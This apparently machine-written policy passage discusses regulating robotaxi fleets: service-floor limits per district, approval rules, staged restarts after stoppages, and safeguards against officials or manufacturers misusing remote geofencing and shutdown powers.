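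A limit on how far service may fall in any district addresses the harm directly, but it has to allow for chance variation. Suppose a district with 100 trips a week has an average wait of 6 minutes, and individual waits have a standard deviation of 4 minutes. A 7-minute limit on the weekly average would cause a false alarm in about 0.6% of weeks, or about 16 times a year across 50 such districts. Requiring two bad weeks in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm every ten years, but a real delay would last a week longer before anyone acted. The rule should also count refused and expired requests, or the operator could meet the limit by turning customers away.

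Such a limit can also cost operators money. An operator that loses $4 on each of 100 daily trips in an outlying district can recover the loss by adding 4 cents to each of 10,000 trips across the city. A small operator with the same loss but only 500 trips would have to add 80 cents to each, and might leave the city instead.

The limit would be especially useful alongside a cap on fleet size. Suppose an operator has 80 cars in the centre and 20 in an outlying district, and a regulator orders it to remove 20 cars to reduce congestion. An optimizer that keeps the most profitable trips could withdraw every car from the outlying district, so the remedy for a blockade would cause a delay there.

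Requiring two people to approve any area-wide restriction would make it harder for one manager to punish a district. But in Fort Lee, two officials worked together, so a second signature from the same group would have changed nothing. The second approver should be someone whose career the first cannot affect. To avoid dangerous delays, one person could impose a restriction alone for a few hours.

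After a mass stoppage, the operator should restart its cars in stages. Suppose 800 parked cars each need remote help once in the first ten minutes after setting off, and the staff can handle 20 requests a minute. If all the cars leave together, the last one to ask waits 30 minutes, probably in traffic. If 200 leave every ten minutes, the staff can keep up. The staff finish after 40 minutes either way, but in a staged restart the cars wait in depots instead of on the road. Cars already blocking a lane should move first.

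Routinely switching a restriction off for short periods could show whether it is still useful. If a lower weight for a district reduces the fleet's costs by 3%, removing it in one randomly chosen week out of ten would raise average costs by about 0.3%. This is a reasonable way to test a commercial restriction but a poor way to test one that prevents collisions, since crashes rose when Minnesota shut down its ramp meters.

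The operator can apply most of these controls itself. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation loses this ability once its agents share an environment with other organisations' agents. Likewise, Waymo cannot limit how many robotaxis Zoox sends to the waterfront, so only the city or the state can limit the total.

### Misuse of clearing and shutdown powers

Anyone who can clear or stop a fleet remotely can also isolate people by doing so. Suppose a mayor wants to weaken a protest outside city hall and has an emergency official close the surrounding district to driverless cars, citing public safety. People who depend on those cars cannot reach the protest or get home from it, and residents who have nothing to do with the protest lose their transport too.

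Bryant Walker Smith raised a similar concern after July 4, when some residents wanted to keep robotaxis away from large events. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that a janitor still has to get home in the middle of the night, and an emergency room technician has to reach the hospital. Unnecessary closures will do more harm if robotaxis replace more of the other ways to travel.

Police can already close streets, but a barricade takes many officers and everyone can see it. A single official can send a geofencing message, and customers may notice only that no car is available. An operator could also keep its cars away after an official order had expired and use the order as cover.

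In a precedent from San Francisco, the regional rail operator BART cut off mobile phone service in several stations in August 2011 to disrupt a planned protest, citing passenger safety. California later passed a law that generally requires government agencies to get a court order before interrupting communications. In an emergency, an agency can act first but must apply to a court within hours.

Under Article 3.8, the official who issues a geofencing order chooses how long the closure lasts and can extend it. The article sets no maximum and does not require anyone to publish the order, though an investigator should check the state's Vehicle Code for limits. A company has two minutes to respond, which leaves little time to question an order or notice that it came from an impostor, so it needs a reliable way to verify the sender in place before any emergency begins.

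It is better to limit how officials use the power than to abolish it. Without it, emergency crews would depend on a hotline, which failed badly for San Francisco's dispatchers during the blackout.

Manufacturers can hold a similar power. In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo region, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL. It tested them underground to isolate them from outside signals. Ruter found that Yutong had remote access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, including the systems that control the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could have stopped the bus or made it unusable, but it could not have steered it. The VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely.

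The test showed what was possible on one model. It provided no evidence that Yutong or the Chinese government had stopped a bus or planned to, and Yutong said it complied with the law and used the data for maintenance. A supplier from any country could do the same with the same access, as could a hacker who gained control of the supplier's systems.

Ruter responded with plans for stricter purchasing requirements, firewalls and a delay on incoming updates to allow inspection. The delay would also hold back urgent security repairs. A bus with a driver can run without a connection, but a robotaxi that loses its connection also loses remote help. Robotaxi operators could instead require both the manufacturer and a local engineer to approve each update, and install it on a few cars first. Cars that can leave traffic safely on their own would also do less harm if someone cut the network, although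 this ability would not protect them from a malicious command that they accepted as genuine.

The main safeguards against official misuse have different weaknesses:

| Safeguard | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A closure ends after two hours unless an official renews it | A protest may be over within two hours |
| Published order | The public can see the area, the times, the reason and who gave the order | It may reveal a police operation in progress |
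| Review afterwards | An independent body compares the order with the emergency records | It comes too late for the people affected |

These safeguards work best together. With a two-hour limit, keeping a district closed for a week would take 84 orders, and publication would let residents see how many had been issued. If immediate publication would put someone in danger, the official could delay it for a day. The DMV's freeway ban took effect six days before the department announced it, a delay that would be too long for an order closing a neighborhood.

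Reviewers should examine every closure that coincided with a protest, a strike or a dispute between the city and the district, and compare its boundaries with the location of the reported emergency. They should not rely on random samples, because if only one order was abusive, a random 10% sample would have a one-in-ten chance of including it.
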